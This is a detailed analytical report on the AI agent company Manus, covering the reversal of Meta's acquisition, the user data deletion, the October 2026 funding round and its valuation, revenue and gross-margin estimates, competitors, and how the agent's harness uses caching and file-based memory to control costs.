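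Benchmark had sold its shares to Meta in December, so Tencent must have bought them from Meta. Tencent presumably bought back its own stake as well. Nobody has published the percentages, but the 2025 funding round gives a rough limit for Benchmark's stake. The round raised $75 million at a valuation of about $500 million, or roughly 15% of the company. Benchmark held no more than that unless it also bought shares from other owners. At the buyback price, a 15% stake would have cost Tencent $300 million. Xiao may well have owned more, since he held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. If so, "largest shareholder" in these reports means the largest outside investor.

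Two days after Caixin wrote that the investors had bought the company, Nikkei Asia wrote that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund *would* buy Meta's shares. A Chinese summary of the Nikkei report, 凤凰网科技's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), keeps the future tense. Most likely, the parties had agreed on the sale but not yet completed it. On 11 August, Manus still wrote that it would "soon" be independent.

The reports agree on Tencent's role and the approximate price, which makes both fairly credible even though every source is anonymous. It is less clear who was in charge. 杨 (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, cites a different account from a source who told the Chinese outlet Caiwen in July that regulators directed the change of ownership, and that private investors put up the money to replace Meta's investment so that Meta could leave. The source also expected Tencent to remain an outside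 shareholder with a minority stake. If this is right, Tencent was helping to carry out a government order as well as making an investment.

None of the reports explains why Benchmark stayed out. It had already made a large profit, and returning would have meant reinvesting in a company just after Beijing had prohibited its sale to Americans. Bloomberg wrote in May that China had also barred major technology companies, including ByteDance and the AI developer Moonshot, from accepting American capital without approval. The buyback removed Manus's best-known American investor, whose stake went to a Chinese company, eight months after Meta had promised to end Chinese ownership.

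### What happened to the money

It is unclear whether Meta lost money. Nikkei described the total as about equal to what Meta had originally paid, which it put at $2 billion. If the Wall Street Journal's figure of $2.5 billion is right, Meta would have lost $500 million on the shares, plus whatever it had already paid to keep staff.

Even if Meta got all its money back, the buyers got a good deal. According to a Chinese newspaper report cited by 凤凰网科技, Manus's annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million at the time of the acquisition to between $400 million and $500 million in June. The buyers therefore paid roughly the December price for a business with at least four times the recurring revenue. The newspaper attributed part of that growth to support from Meta's advertising system, which Manus could not count on after the separation.

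Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to American regulators for January to March, shows that it spent $372 million in cash on businesses and intangible assets. Meta therefore did not pay $2 billion in cash for Manus in those three months. It must have paid most of the price in the last days of December or after March, unless it used something other than cash.

The accounts also show that Meta owed about $2.17 billion for acquisitions at the end of March, up from $159 million a year earlier. The later figure is close to the reported price of Manus, but it covers all of Meta's acquisitions without naming any, so the similarity could be a coincidence. If the debt was for Manus, Meta paid the sellers only weeks before it had to reverse the deal, or even after the order.

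The figures from later in the year are even less informative. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, Zuckerberg talked at length about agents in his opening remarks without mentioning Manus. Susan Li, the finance chief, highlighted two unusual costs, $2.4 billion related to legal proceedings and $1.2 billion in severance pay, but no loss on Manus. In the third quarter, when the buyback seems to have taken place, Meta (2026) reported $51.6 billion in costs and expenses. A loss of $500 million would be about 1% of that, too small to notice in the headline figures.

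The sellers' side is even harder to follow. If ZhenFund bought back exactly the stake it had sold, at the same price, it would have returned Meta's money after a few months and lost only taxes and fees. Benchmark kept its gain, which was about four times its investment if Meta paid $2 billion for the company and five times if it paid $2.5 billion. Tencent had to find extra money for Benchmark's shares. Nobody has published how much each buyer contributed, whether the founders put back what they had received, or what happened to the bonuses that Meta had promised to staff.

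### Deleting eight months of data

Manus confirmed the separation on 11 August. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), the company announced that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated on or after 29 December 2025. Chen and Woo reported the announcement for Reuters the same day. Affected users had until the morning of 23 August to back up their data and could upload it again from 25 August.

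Manus chose the cutoff because Meta acquired it on 29 December. Its help pages call this date "Acquisition Day" and set the cutoff at midnight Pacific Time, when the day began at Meta's headquarters in California. Manus's use of this date also helps to settle when the deal closed.

The announcement attributes the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", and the help pages refer to "affected regions", but neither names the places. Manus gave its deadlines in Singapore time and repeated the main ones in US Eastern and Central European time, which suggests that some affected users were in America and Europe. But it has many customers in both places and might have included those times anyway.

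The deletion makes more sense as a response to privacy or data-transfer rules that restrict what a company can pass on when its owners change than as a response to the Chinese order. If Beijing had wanted Manus to delete everything it had collected under Meta, the deletion should have covered all users, and Manus could hardly have invited them to upload the same data two days later. Users who downloaded their files and uploaded them again were choosing to give their data to the newly independent company. Manus has not confirmed this explanation.

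What a user lost depended on the age of the account and of any paid subscription. Manus' *Service Change Overview*, a set of help pages, divided the affected accounts into types A, B and C:

| Affected account | What Manus deleted | What happened to a paid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Type A: opened before 29 December, with no paid plan or one that began before that date | Tasks created or updated since 29 December, and connections to other services | Continued, with a month's worth of extra credits |
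| Type B: opened before 29 December, with a paid plan that began later | The same | Cancelled, with a partial refund |
| Type C: opened since 29 December, or with an e-mail address or other user details changed since then | The whole account and everything in it | Cancelled, with a partial refund and repayment of unused balances |

The rule for changed details could affect long-standing customers. Someone who joined in April 2025 and changed their e-mail address the following February was a type C user, so Manus deleted even their tasks from 2025. If a team account's owner was a type C user, Manus deleted the entire team, including the work of colleagues who had joined earlier.

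Manus has not published the number of people affected. It has "millions of users" in total, and those outside the affected regions could keep using the agent throughout.

### Backing up and coming back

Affected users had just under twelve days to save their work. The backup tool produced an encrypted file of their tasks, which could run to tens of gigabytes, and Manus recommended sending it directly to Google Drive or OneDrive. The file did not update automatically, so anyone who kept working had to make another backup before the deadline. Type C users also needed a small account file to prove who they were. If they forgot it, Manus promised to email it to them, but this would not recover their tasks.

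In a team, only the owner could make a backup that Manus would accept later. Other members could export a readable copy of their tasks but could not load it back into the agent. Manus also ended Facebook login, so people who had no other login had to add one before they could start.

According to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*, people who joined Manus with a Facebook account connected Manus to their Accounts Center, where Meta keeps settings and personal details for its various apps. Meta then shared information from there with Manus to personalise the service. Fan and Griffin's report that the companies stopped "data sharing" in June suggests that some data may also have moved from Manus to Meta.

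Manus's announcement and help pages cover only the data Manus held and do not mention copies Meta might have received. On 25 August, users could see that their old tasks had disappeared, but they could not tell whether anything remained on a backup server or in Meta's systems.

The deletion ran from 8 a.m. on 23 August to 8 a.m. on 25 August, Singapore time, and affected users were locked out throughout. Manus also suspended customer support for all users, including automated support, because the work affected support systems.

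Websites that affected users had built and published with Manus also went offline. Manus said they would stay offline until the owner restored the backup, so a shop owner who was slow to respond could be without a website for weeks. Each user could restore only once and had to reconnect other services manually. There was no deadline for restoring, but the user's own files were the only remaining copy.

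Customers whose plans Manus cancelled received a refund for the unused part and kept free access at the same level until the deletion began. Manus aimed to process these refunds within seven days. Apple made an exception to its usual procedure so that Manus could request refunds for all affected App Store customers together. Users whose refunds failed needed an encrypted receipt from an e-mail to claim their money, because Manus was also deleting the account and subscription records used to produce it.

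To win these customers back, Manus offered 90% off the first month to those who had been paying for type B and C accounts. For most of them, the offer covered plans costing $20 to $200 a month. Affected users of the free version could get half off the first month of a paid plan. Both offers lasted 90 days from 25 August.

The discounts probably cost Manus little compared with the risk of losing the customers. Every affected customer who had started paying since the acquisition had to decide whether to subscribe again. If ARR did grow at least fourfold between December and June, most of Manus's subscription income came from those newer plans, unless existing customers had been upgrading on a large scale. Manus has not reported how many people restored their data or returned as paying customers.

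### Independence on 1 September

Manus announced on 1 September that it had "formally resumed independent operations" and that its founding team would continue to lead the company. It thanked users for putting up with the interruption and reminded those who had not yet restored their data that they still could.

The short statement does not name Meta or the new shareholders, or give the price or the date Meta handed over its shares. On 11 August Manus described its independence as still to come, and three weeks later as complete, so the handover probably took place between those dates.

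## Who invested in October 2026, and on what terms?

Manus announced on 8 October, five weeks after becoming independent again, that it had raised more than $500 million. It named five investors, all Chinese, but did not give a valuation. The $4 billion valuation in most headlines comes from a Bloomberg report published three weeks earlier, and nobody involved in the round has confirmed it on the record.

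### From the first report to the announcement

Bloomberg wrote on 17 September that Manus was close to completing a $500 million round that would double its valuation to $4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Manus即将完成5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said talks were continuing and the terms could still change. It was unclear who the new investors were, and Manus, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund did not respond to requests for comment.

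Other outlets soon repeated the figure, including 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) a day later. The articles all seem to rely on the same unnamed people, so the repetition does not make the valuation any more certain.

The company announced the round on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) reports that the company had "recently" completed the round, with Boyu Capital and IDG Capital leading and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund investing again. English-language coverage, such as TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026), followed within hours.

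The amount raised fits Bloomberg's report, so its sources evidently knew what the parties were discussing in September. The $4 billion valuation is therefore credible for that time, but the final valuation could have been different, especially as the round came to more than $500 million. Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, attributes the valuation to Bloomberg, not to the company.

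Nobody has named the company that issued the new shares. 可 writes that the WeChat post announcing the round came from Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology and calls it Manus's parent company, although Manus has its headquarters in Singapore and a separate Singapore company runs the product outside China. This may mean little, since a group that wants to reach Chinese readers would naturally use its Chinese company's WeChat account. Manus reported the total in US dollars, and the investors may have paid in dollars too, which would fit a purchase of shares in a company outside mainland China. Manus's parent was previously registered in the Cayman Islands.

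### The investors

Boyu Capital is a Chinese private equity firm, best known abroad for agreeing in November 2025 to buy up to 60% of Starbucks's retail business in China. Its founders include Alvin Jiang, a grandson of Jiang Zemin, China's president from 1993 to 2003. There is no public evidence that this family tie played any part in the round, though a company that had just been in trouble with the state might value such a connection.

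IDG Capital has invested in Chinese startups since the 1990s and was one of Tencent's first outside investors. It began as the Chinese venture arm of International Data Group, an American publisher, and is now a separate firm run from China.

The other three investors had owned part of Manus before Meta bought it, and the August buyback had made Tencent the largest outside shareholder. An early investment by Tencent and HSG valued the company at only about $100 million, based on figures in SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025). HSG was the Chinese business of the American venture firm Sequoia Capital until Sequoia decided in 2023 to split up. ZhenFund invests mainly in very young companies. It and HSG had known Ji Yichao, Manus's chief scientist, since backing his earlier startup.

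No American firm is among the five. The US Treasury's inquiry into Benchmark's investment and Beijing's reported restrictions on American capital had given such firms reasons not to invest. It is unclear whether Manus approached any American investors or whether any turned it down.

American investors may still have money in the round indirectly. Chinese venture and private equity firms have long managed money for American pension funds and university endowments, and the firms in this round have not said which of their funds they used.

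### Why the buyback was different money

The October round is easy to confuse with the August buyback, because Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part in both and the press described both as fundraising. In July, for example, Caproasia's *Singapore-Based $2 Billion AI Agent Startup Manus AI in Talks with Tencent* (2026) described the buyback plan as an attempt to raise $1 billion at a $2 billion valuation. The $1 billion was meant for undoing Meta's purchase rather than for running Manus.

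In the buyback, investors paid Meta for existing shares, so Manus gained no cash. In an ordinary funding round, a company sells new shares and keeps the money. Existing owners who do not buy new shares end up with a smaller percentage of a company that has more cash.

| Date | Transaction | Amount | Reported value of Manus | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | Early funding from Tencent, HSG and others | A little over $10 million | About $100 million | Manus |
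| April 2025 | Round led by Benchmark | $75 million | About $500 million | Manus |
| December 2025 | Purchase by Meta | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | The same | Manus's shareholders |
| August 2026 | Buyback | About $2 billion | $2 billion | Meta |
| October 2026 | Round led by Boyu and IDG | More than $500 million | $4 billion | Presumably Manus |

Before October, Manus itself had received only about $85 million of the $4.5 billion or more in the table. The new round brought in roughly six times its total earlier funding.

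The last entry includes "presumably" because some of the October money could in principle have gone towards the buyback after the fact. If Manus had borrowed to help pay Meta, it could use the new cash to repay the loan. Or Boyu and IDG could have bought some of their shares from the August buyers, who would then have recovered part of what they had spent.

No published report describes either arrangement, and there are reasons to doubt that refinancing was the main purpose. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund put more money in, which would be odd if they were trying to recover what they put in in August. And $500 million would have covered only a quarter of the buyback price.

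The founders' position is harder to judge because Manus has not said how they paid for their shares. 金融界 writes that they joined the existing investors in the buyback, and they probably had less cash than Tencent did. They could have borrowed the money, or sold some shares in October to pay for those they bought in August.

### What a $4 billion valuation means for the owners

A post-money valuation includes the money just invested in a company, unlike a pre-money valuation. 凤凰网 and 金融界 do not specify whether Bloomberg's figure was pre-money or post-money. Journalists often quote post-money valuations, so the figure is more likely to be post-money.

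If the $4 billion valuation is post-money, a $500 million investment buys 12.5% of Manus. The owners who paid $2 billion for the whole company in August keep the other 87.5%, worth $3.5 billion on paper. If the valuation is pre-money, Manus is worth $4.5 billion after the round, and the same investment buys 11.1%.

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical 100 million existing shares. The real number is not public, but it does not affect the percentages.

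| | $4 billion is post-money | $4 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $3.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Price of one share | $35 | $40 |
| New shares sold for $500 million | 14.3 million | 12.5 million |
| Value after the round | $4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Stake bought with the new money | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Value of the existing shares | $3.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Gain on the $2 billion buyback | 75% | 100% |

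For the new investors, the difference is less than one and a half percentage points. For the existing owners, it is worth $500 million.

The share of the company sold also depends on the exact size of the round. At a post-money valuation of $4 billion, each $50 million buys 1.25% of the company, so a $600 million round would have bought 15%.

Boyu and IDG together must own less than 12.5%, because the three returning investors bought some of the new shares. To keep the same percentage of a company, an owner has to buy that percentage of each new share issue. Benchmark's old stake was probably no more than about 15%. To maintain a stake of that size, Tencent would have had to spend $75 million in October. If it had bought no new shares, its stake would have fallen from 15% to about 13.1%.

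Benchmark missed a gain by staying out of the buyback. A 15% stake would have cost it $300 million in August and would now be worth $525 million on paper. Most or all of that gain presumably went to Tencent.

Meta gave up Manus for about $2 billion in August, and by mid-September investors were negotiating over a valuation of at least $3.5 billion, excluding the new investment. Meta had little room to hold out for more, because the Chinese government had ordered it to give up the company and few buyers were likely to be acceptable to Beijing. The price Meta had paid in December was also the obvious one to use.

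For the same reason, the doubling from $2 billion in August to $4 billion in October does not show that Manus became twice as valuable. The August price came from a forced sale and was probably too low. The October price is better evidence of what investors think Manus is worth, because the company could turn down a bad offer.

The valuation is more credible because Boyu and IDG led the round. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund already owned shares, so a high valuation made their existing holdings look better. Boyu and IDG were new investors and had good reason to bargain, since a higher price meant a smaller stake for their money, though they may also have been competing with other investors for a place in the round.

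### Terms that remain private

How good a deal is depends on more than the price. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders if someone buys the company. Suppose the October investors have this right and someone later buys Manus for $1 billion. Their 12.5% would be worth $125 million, but they could take back their $500 million instead, leaving $500 million for the owners of the other 87.5%.

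Investors with that kind of protection can accept a high valuation because they lose less if it turns out to be wrong. The $4 billion valuation is also calculated as if every share were worth as much as the new ones. If the older shares carry weaker rights, they are worth less, and the company is worth less than $4 billion. The $3.5 billion figure for the existing owners is therefore best read as an upper estimate.

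Investors in Chinese startups also often get the right to demand their money back, usually with interest, if the company has not gone public by an agreed date. Manus reportedly hopes to list in Hong Kong. If Manus's investors have this right and the listing falls through, the money they invested could become a debt.

Manus has not disclosed whether the October investors have either of these rights, how much each of them contributed, or whether they paid the whole amount at once. It is also not clear who sits on the board. Benchmark, which had a seat, no longer owns any shares, and Boyu and IDG would normally expect some say in a company after leading a round this size.

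### What the money is for

Manus has not explained in detail how it will spend the money, but it plans to hire more people in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). It has also begun to build teams to develop products for the Chinese market (Stenlund, *Efter stoppad Meta-affär*, 2026).

This is a change of direction for Manus, which had withdrawn from China only fifteen months earlier. The company has not said how many people it wants to hire or how it will divide the jobs between China and other countries.

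Hiring alone is unlikely to use up $500 million soon. Manus had 105 employees in December 2025. Even if it grew to 400 people at an average cost of $250,000 a year each, its payroll would be $100 million a year, and the new money would cover that for five years even with no revenue. Manus probably needs the rest for the language models and virtual computers that run its agent, which cost more with every task customers give it. It may also want a reserve after a year in which it changed owners twice.

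By the time the round closed, the two founders whom Chinese officials had stopped from leaving the country in March could travel again, which removed one worry for investors. Stenlund reports that both attended the company's latest product launch in Singapore.

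## Does Manus's revenue support the reported $4 billion valuation?

The latest public figures support the valuation, as long as Manus has kept most of its customers since leaving Meta. At the end of June 2026, Manus was reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of $400 million to $500 million a year. A $4 billion valuation is 8 to 10 times that, whereas Meta paid at least 16 times Manus's revenue in December 2025. But the June figures come from unnamed people and date from before Manus cancelled subscriptions in August. Manus has also never published how much of its revenue is left after paying for the language models that do its customers' work.

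### The revenue figures

Manus last published its own figures in December 2025, when it reported ARR above $100 million and a revenue run rate above $125 million. All later figures come from the press or outside estimates. 虎嗅网's *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人* (2026) cites reports by Caixin and The Information, an American technology news site, that ARR was $400 million to $500 million at the end of June. 钛媒体's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* puts ARR at about $400 million and describes The Information's range as annualised revenue, which would normally include usage fees.

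These reports may not conflict. In December, Manus's run rate was 25% higher than its ARR. If that was still true in June, a run rate of $500 million would correspond to ARR of $400 million.

*Manus at $90M/year*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives the same figure for August 2025 as the founders did. Sacra's later profile of Manus estimates annualised revenue of $450 million in June 2026. This is exactly the midpoint of the range reported in the press, so the estimate probably isn't independent of those reports. The profile is also careless in places. It describes Manus running an invitation-only test throughout 2024, but the team didn't start work on the agent until October of that year.

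| Date | Amount | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $90 million | Run rate | The founders, in zhangxinyue |
| Mid-December 2025 | More than $100 million | ARR | Manus |
| Mid-December 2025 | More than $125 million | Run rate | Manus |
| End of 2025 | $127 million | Annualised revenue (estimate) | Sacra |
| End of June 2026 | About $400 million | ARR | 钛媒体 |
| End of June 2026 | $400 million to $500 million | Annualised revenue, or ARR in some accounts | The Information, in 钛媒体 |
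| June 2026 | $450 million | Annualised revenue (estimate) | Sacra |

There is no public revenue figure for any date after June, and the October funding announcement did not include one. 王智远 (2026) points out in *谁在给Manus定价？* that no auditor has confirmed the June numbers.

In May, some investors heard a projection of about $1 billion in revenue for 2026. Manus is unlikely to earn that much in the calendar year. If its run rate climbed steadily from $125 million to $450 million, it earned roughly $130 million to $145 million in the first half, so it would need six or seven times as much in the second. The projection is more plausible as a run rate for December, which would require growth of about 14% a month from June.

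### Why the multiple fell while the price doubled

Investors often value a young company at a multiple of its annual revenue because it has no steady profits. The result depends on which measure of revenue they use.

| Transaction | Price | Annual revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's purchase, December 2025 | $2 billion | $100 million (ARR) | 20 |
| Meta's purchase, December 2025 | $2 billion | $125 million (run rate) | 16 |
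| Buyback, August 2026 | $2 billion | $400 million to $500 million | 4 to 5 |
| Funding round, October 2026 | $4 billion | $400 million to $500 million | 8 to 10 |

If Meta paid $2.5 billion, as the Wall Street Journal reported, its multiples were 25 and 20.

The valuation doubled between Meta's purchase and the October round, but revenue more than tripled, so the new investors paid about half as much as Meta for each dollar of revenue. Meta had paid for future growth. If a company's revenue grows 20% a month, a price of 20 times revenue is less than 7 times revenue six months later. By October much of that growth had happened, and companies can rarely keep growing that fast as they get larger.

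The October multiple is even lower if the $4 billion is post-money, as 钛媒体 describes it. Excluding the new cash, the business would then be valued at $3.5 billion, or 7 to 9 times its June revenue.

王智远 suggests that revenue may have had little effect on the valuation, because $4 billion is exactly twice the $2 billion buyback price that 财新网's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August. Investors often negotiate up from the last price, but both numbers are round figures from anonymous sources, so the exact ratio is weak evidence.

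### How much of the growth came from Meta?

Most of Manus's revenue growth since December happened while Meta owned the company and promoted it to advertisers. DoNews reports that revenue grew fastest under Meta and that Meta opened the agent to more than 10 million advertisers. It quotes Guo Tao, an adviser to Wuhan's commerce bureau, who expects growth to slow sharply if Manus depended heavily on Meta.

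Manus's revenue grew fastest in dollars after the sale to Meta, but the difference is less clear in percentage terms. Manus reported growth of more than 20% a month between October and mid-December, before the sale. Continued growth of 20% a month would have taken its run rate from $125 million to about $400 million by the end of June. That is within the reported range, which suggests that Meta added little to Manus's growth.

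However, two months is a short record, and Manus chose to publicise those two months. Over the full period from August to December, the run rate rose from $90 million to $125 million, about 9% a month. At that pace, it would have reached about $215 million in June, less than half of the $450 million midpoint. Meta's contribution could have been between about a tenth and about half of June revenue, depending on which period is the better guide.

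A close rival's growth makes the lower end more likely. Genspark, an American company with a similar agent, reported adding $150 million in ARR in the first three months of 2026. Manus added about $325 million to its run rate in a little over six months, almost the same pace, but Genspark grew without Meta's help.

The number of advertisers is another rough check. For the whole $325 million to come from advertisers on Manus's $20 monthly plan, about 1.35 million of the 10 million, or more than one in eight, would have had to subscribe within about four months of Manus's appearance in Ads Manager. On the $200 plan, 135,000 would have been enough. Meta probably brought in many customers, but only an unusually strong response from advertisers would explain all the growth. Monthly revenue figures would show whether growth sped up after February, but Manus hasn't published any.

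Manus also doesn't necessarily lose the customers Meta brought in, since an advertiser who subscribed in March could keep using the agent after the separation. The August data deletion was a more direct threat, because Manus cancelled paid plans that affected customers had started since the acquisition, whether or not they had come through Meta.

The table shows what different losses would do to the multiple, starting from $450 million.

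| Share of revenue lost | Revenue left | $4 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | $450 million | 8.9 |
| 10% | $405 million | 9.9 |
| 25% | $338 million | 11.9 |
| 50% | $225 million | 17.8 |

Manus would have to lose about 44% of its June revenue for the October investors' price to reach 16 times its run rate, the multiple Meta paid. Manus could also regain lost revenue. If it grew 10% a month, it would make up a 25% loss in about three months.

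虎嗅网 takes the speed of the funding round as a sign that the upheaval had not stalled the business. Boyu and IDG probably saw newer figures than the public has, so their decision to invest is some reassurance. But affected users could not restore their data until 25 August, and investors were already negotiating in mid-September, so they had little time to see how many customers came back. Tian Feng, cited by 王智远, wants at least two quarters of results, including how many paying customers stay and how much they keep spending. Manus will complete its first two full quarters of independence in March 2027.

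### What a task costs Manus

Supplying ordinary software to one more customer costs little. An agent's costs rise with use because it runs a trained language model (a process called inference) and a virtual computer for every task.

Most of the tokens Manus pays for are ones the model reads rather than writes. *Manus的生存悖论* (嗅态, 2026) puts Manus's ratio of tokens read to tokens written at about 100 to 1. At every step, the model rereads the task's history and then writes perhaps one short command. A supplier can cache its processing of the unchanged part of that history and charge much less when the model reads it again.

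Suppose a model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and each written token costs five times as much as each token read. Reading then accounts for 95% of the bill. If 90% of the tokens read are cached and cost a tenth of the normal price, the total bill falls by 77%. Manus can therefore save far more by keeping earlier text unchanged between steps, so it can reuse the cache, than by shortening the model's answers.

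The best-known figure for Manus's costs dates from March 2025, when the product was invitation-only and Manus was not yet charging users. The Information's *Salesforce and Manus Show the High Cost of Agents* (2025) reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Manus paid Anthropic an average of $2 per task. If Manus had sold an unlimited plan for $19 a month, a customer who ran ten tasks in a month would have cost it $20 in model fees, before virtual computers and staff.

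The figure of $2 per task is out of date. According to Sacra, version 1.5 cut the average task time from 15 minutes to under 4 in October 2025, and Manus says version 2.0 is cheaper to run. Nobody has published a newer figure.

Manus limits its losses from heavy users by selling credits. Tasks that need more tokens, computer time or outside services use more credits. According to TMTPOST's *AI Agent Manus Unveils Pricing Plans* (2025), the first paid plans cost $39 a month for 3,900 credits and $199 for 19,900, or about one cent per credit. Sacra reports that tasks use 200 to 900 credits, so customers paid about $2 to $9 per task. By those figures, the price of even a simple task roughly covered the average model bill.

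By October 2026, the price of a credit had halved. nocode.mba's *Manus AI Pricing 2026* lists plans at $20 for 4,000 credits and $40 for 8,000, and TrustRadius' *Manus AI Pricing Plan Options* adds one at $200 for 40,000. If tasks still use as many credits as before, customers now pay $1 to $4.50 per task, and Manus would have had to halve its cost per task to keep the same margin.

Free users add to Manus's costs because Manus pays its suppliers for whatever those users consume. Each free user gets 300 credits a day, or 9,000 over a 30-day month, worth $45 at the price subscribers pay. Most free users surely use much less than that.

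### How much of the revenue is left

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. 钛媒体 says 75% to 80% is usual for subscription software (SaaS). DoNews puts Manus's margin at about 50% but doesn't cite any accounts. That number may well come from *gross profit per token* (Tunguz, 2025), a blog post that assumes a 50% margin for Manus because this is "typical for agent-based SaaS models". The post's figure is a guess based on the industry, so Manus's real margin remains unknown.

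If the guess of a 50% gross margin is right, revenue of $450 million leaves a gross profit of $225 million, and the $4 billion valuation is about 18 times that. A software company with a 75% margin would reach the same multiple of gross profit at more than 13 times revenue. Manus, at about 9 times revenue, is therefore less cheap than it looks next to ordinary software companies. At a 25% margin, the valuation would be about 36 times gross profit.

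Based on its own figures, Manus had processed 147 trillion tokens by mid-December 2025 and earned less than $125 million from the agent, or less than 85 cents per million tokens. It made a gross profit only if its average supplier cost per million tokens, including free use and virtual computers, was below that.

New users mainly generate calls to other companies' models, and Manus has to pay for those calls. Sacra's profile cites this reliance on outside models as the reason each additional user costs Manus little, which it counts as a strength. Sacra's *Competing Agent Platforms Squeezing Margins* is more convincing when it warns that higher model prices would quickly reduce Manus's margin unless Manus raised its own prices or limited usage.

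Even if Manus published its gross margin, investors would need to check how it was calculated. The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* (2026) reports that some AI startups record part of their inference spending as marketing, which raises their reported gross margins without changing their total losses. A Hong Kong listing would force Manus to publish audited accounts, where investors could see how it classifies the cost of free users.

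### How investors value other agent companies

Cursor, the coding tool that helped inspire Manus, had annualised revenue of $2.7 billion in the spring of 2026, up from $1 billion in November. SpaceX had an option to buy it for $60 billion, or about 22 times revenue, and 财新网 ran a June headline about SpaceX acquiring it for shares. The Information put Cursor's gross margin at minus 23% for the quarter ending in January, so it spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. The margin had only recently turned positive.

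Buyers will evidently pay a high multiple of revenue for fast growth even when margins are poor. But SpaceX was negotiating to buy all of Cursor, as Meta was with Manus in December, and a buyer of a whole company may expect benefits for its other businesses. Cursor's multiple is therefore more comparable to the 16 to 20 times revenue that Meta paid than to the multiple in the October round.

Genspark is closer to Manus in its product and type of funding. It extended a funding round at a post-money valuation of $2.6 billion, up from $1.6 billion in March. It did not disclose its total ARR with that valuation, but it added $150 million in early 2026, so the total was at least that much. Sacra put its annualised revenue at $36 million in May 2025. If Genspark kept that revenue and added $150 million, its valuation was at most about 14 times revenue, and probably less because it could also have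 grown in other months. Manus's multiple of 8 to 10 is probably not far from Genspark's.

Revenue multiples can't explain every price in this market. 王智远 reports that Instinct, a startup with 14 employees that makes a personal agent, raised $1 billion in September at a post-money valuation of $10 billion. A month earlier, it was valued at $2.5 billion. It had no published revenue and had begun a small invitation-only test in August. The investors included Benchmark, which had stayed out of the Manus buyback.

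Manus's valuation is less than half of Instinct's, despite its hundreds of millions of dollars in reported revenue. Some of that discount may reflect doubts about how much revenue survived the separation. Manus is also harder to sell. Investors in an American startup can hope that a large technology company will buy it at a high price, but Beijing has already stopped Manus's owners from selling to one.

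## What does Manus sell now, and who competes with it?

Manus sells subscriptions to an agent that does office work, writes software and makes videos on a virtual computer. In September 2026 it released a new version, Manus 2.0, and a separate app called Cue, whose agents can answer the phone and spend money. Its competitors include Meta, its former owner; some of the companies that supply its models; and free software that people run themselves. All of them need access to other companies' websites for their agents, and in September Amazon blocked Meta's.

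### How the agent works

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), an essay by Manus's chief scientist, Ji, is the fullest public account of Manus's design. Ji had trained his own language models at his previous startup, and GPT-3 made them irrelevant almost overnight. At Manus he decided to build around other companies' models, which let the team ship improvements in hours rather than weeks and benefit whenever a supplier released a better model. The team had rebuilt the harness four times by July 2025 and has replaced it since, so some details below are probably out of date.

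A typical task took about 50 tool calls, each a single action in the agent's loop. At each step the model reads its context, which contains its instructions, a list of its tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The harness adds each new action and result to the end, so the context keeps growing.

Caching makes this affordable by letting the supplier reuse the numbers a model has already computed for each token. Those numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so the supplier can reuse them only if the next request starts with exactly the same text. In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens for new text read by Claude Sonnet and $0.30 for cached text.

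Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and every step adds 1,000 more. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step and 59,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of 1.725 million across all fifty steps. Without a cache, that costs $5.18. With a perfect cache, Manus pays full price for each token only once, and the cost falls to about 68 cents, not counting the model's answers or any fee for storing the cache.

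The saving disappears if the beginning of the context changes. Ji gives the example of a clock showing seconds at the top of the instructions. It would change the text at every step, and Manus would pay close to $5.18 again. For the same reason, the harness never edited the record of earlier steps.

Tools caused a similar problem. Their descriptions sit near the start of the context, so removing one halfway through a task would invalidate the cache for everything after it. Manus therefore kept the list of tools unchanged and stopped the model from choosing certain tools at certain moments. Browser tools all had names beginning with "browser" and command-line tools had names beginning with "shell", so the harness could limit the model to one group by controlling how the name started.

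Manus used files as the agent's long-term memory. At the time, models could read about 128,000 tokens at once. A few long web pages or PDFs could fill that space, and models often performed worse well before reaching the limit. The harness could drop a web page from the context if it kept the address, or a document if it kept the file's location. Ji wanted every cut to be reversible because nobody can predict which detail the agent will need ten steps later.

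The agent rewrote its on-screen to-do list so that its goals appeared again at the end of the context, where the model was less likely to lose track of them. Manus also left failed actions in the record to make the model less likely to repeat them. Because repetition tended to make the agent treat all the CVs in a batch of 20 alike, Manus introduced small variations in wording and format.

The code runs on virtual machines from E2B, a company that rents them out for AI agents. The machines use software originally developed by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Each can run programs and a web browser for hours, and paying users could keep their files on one for up to 14 days. Manus is also a direct AWS customer, running on its infrastructure and using Bedrock, its service for accessing models from several companies, according to Amazon's *Manus Selects AWS to Power General Purpose AI Agent Serving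 Millions* (2025).

### Manus 2.0

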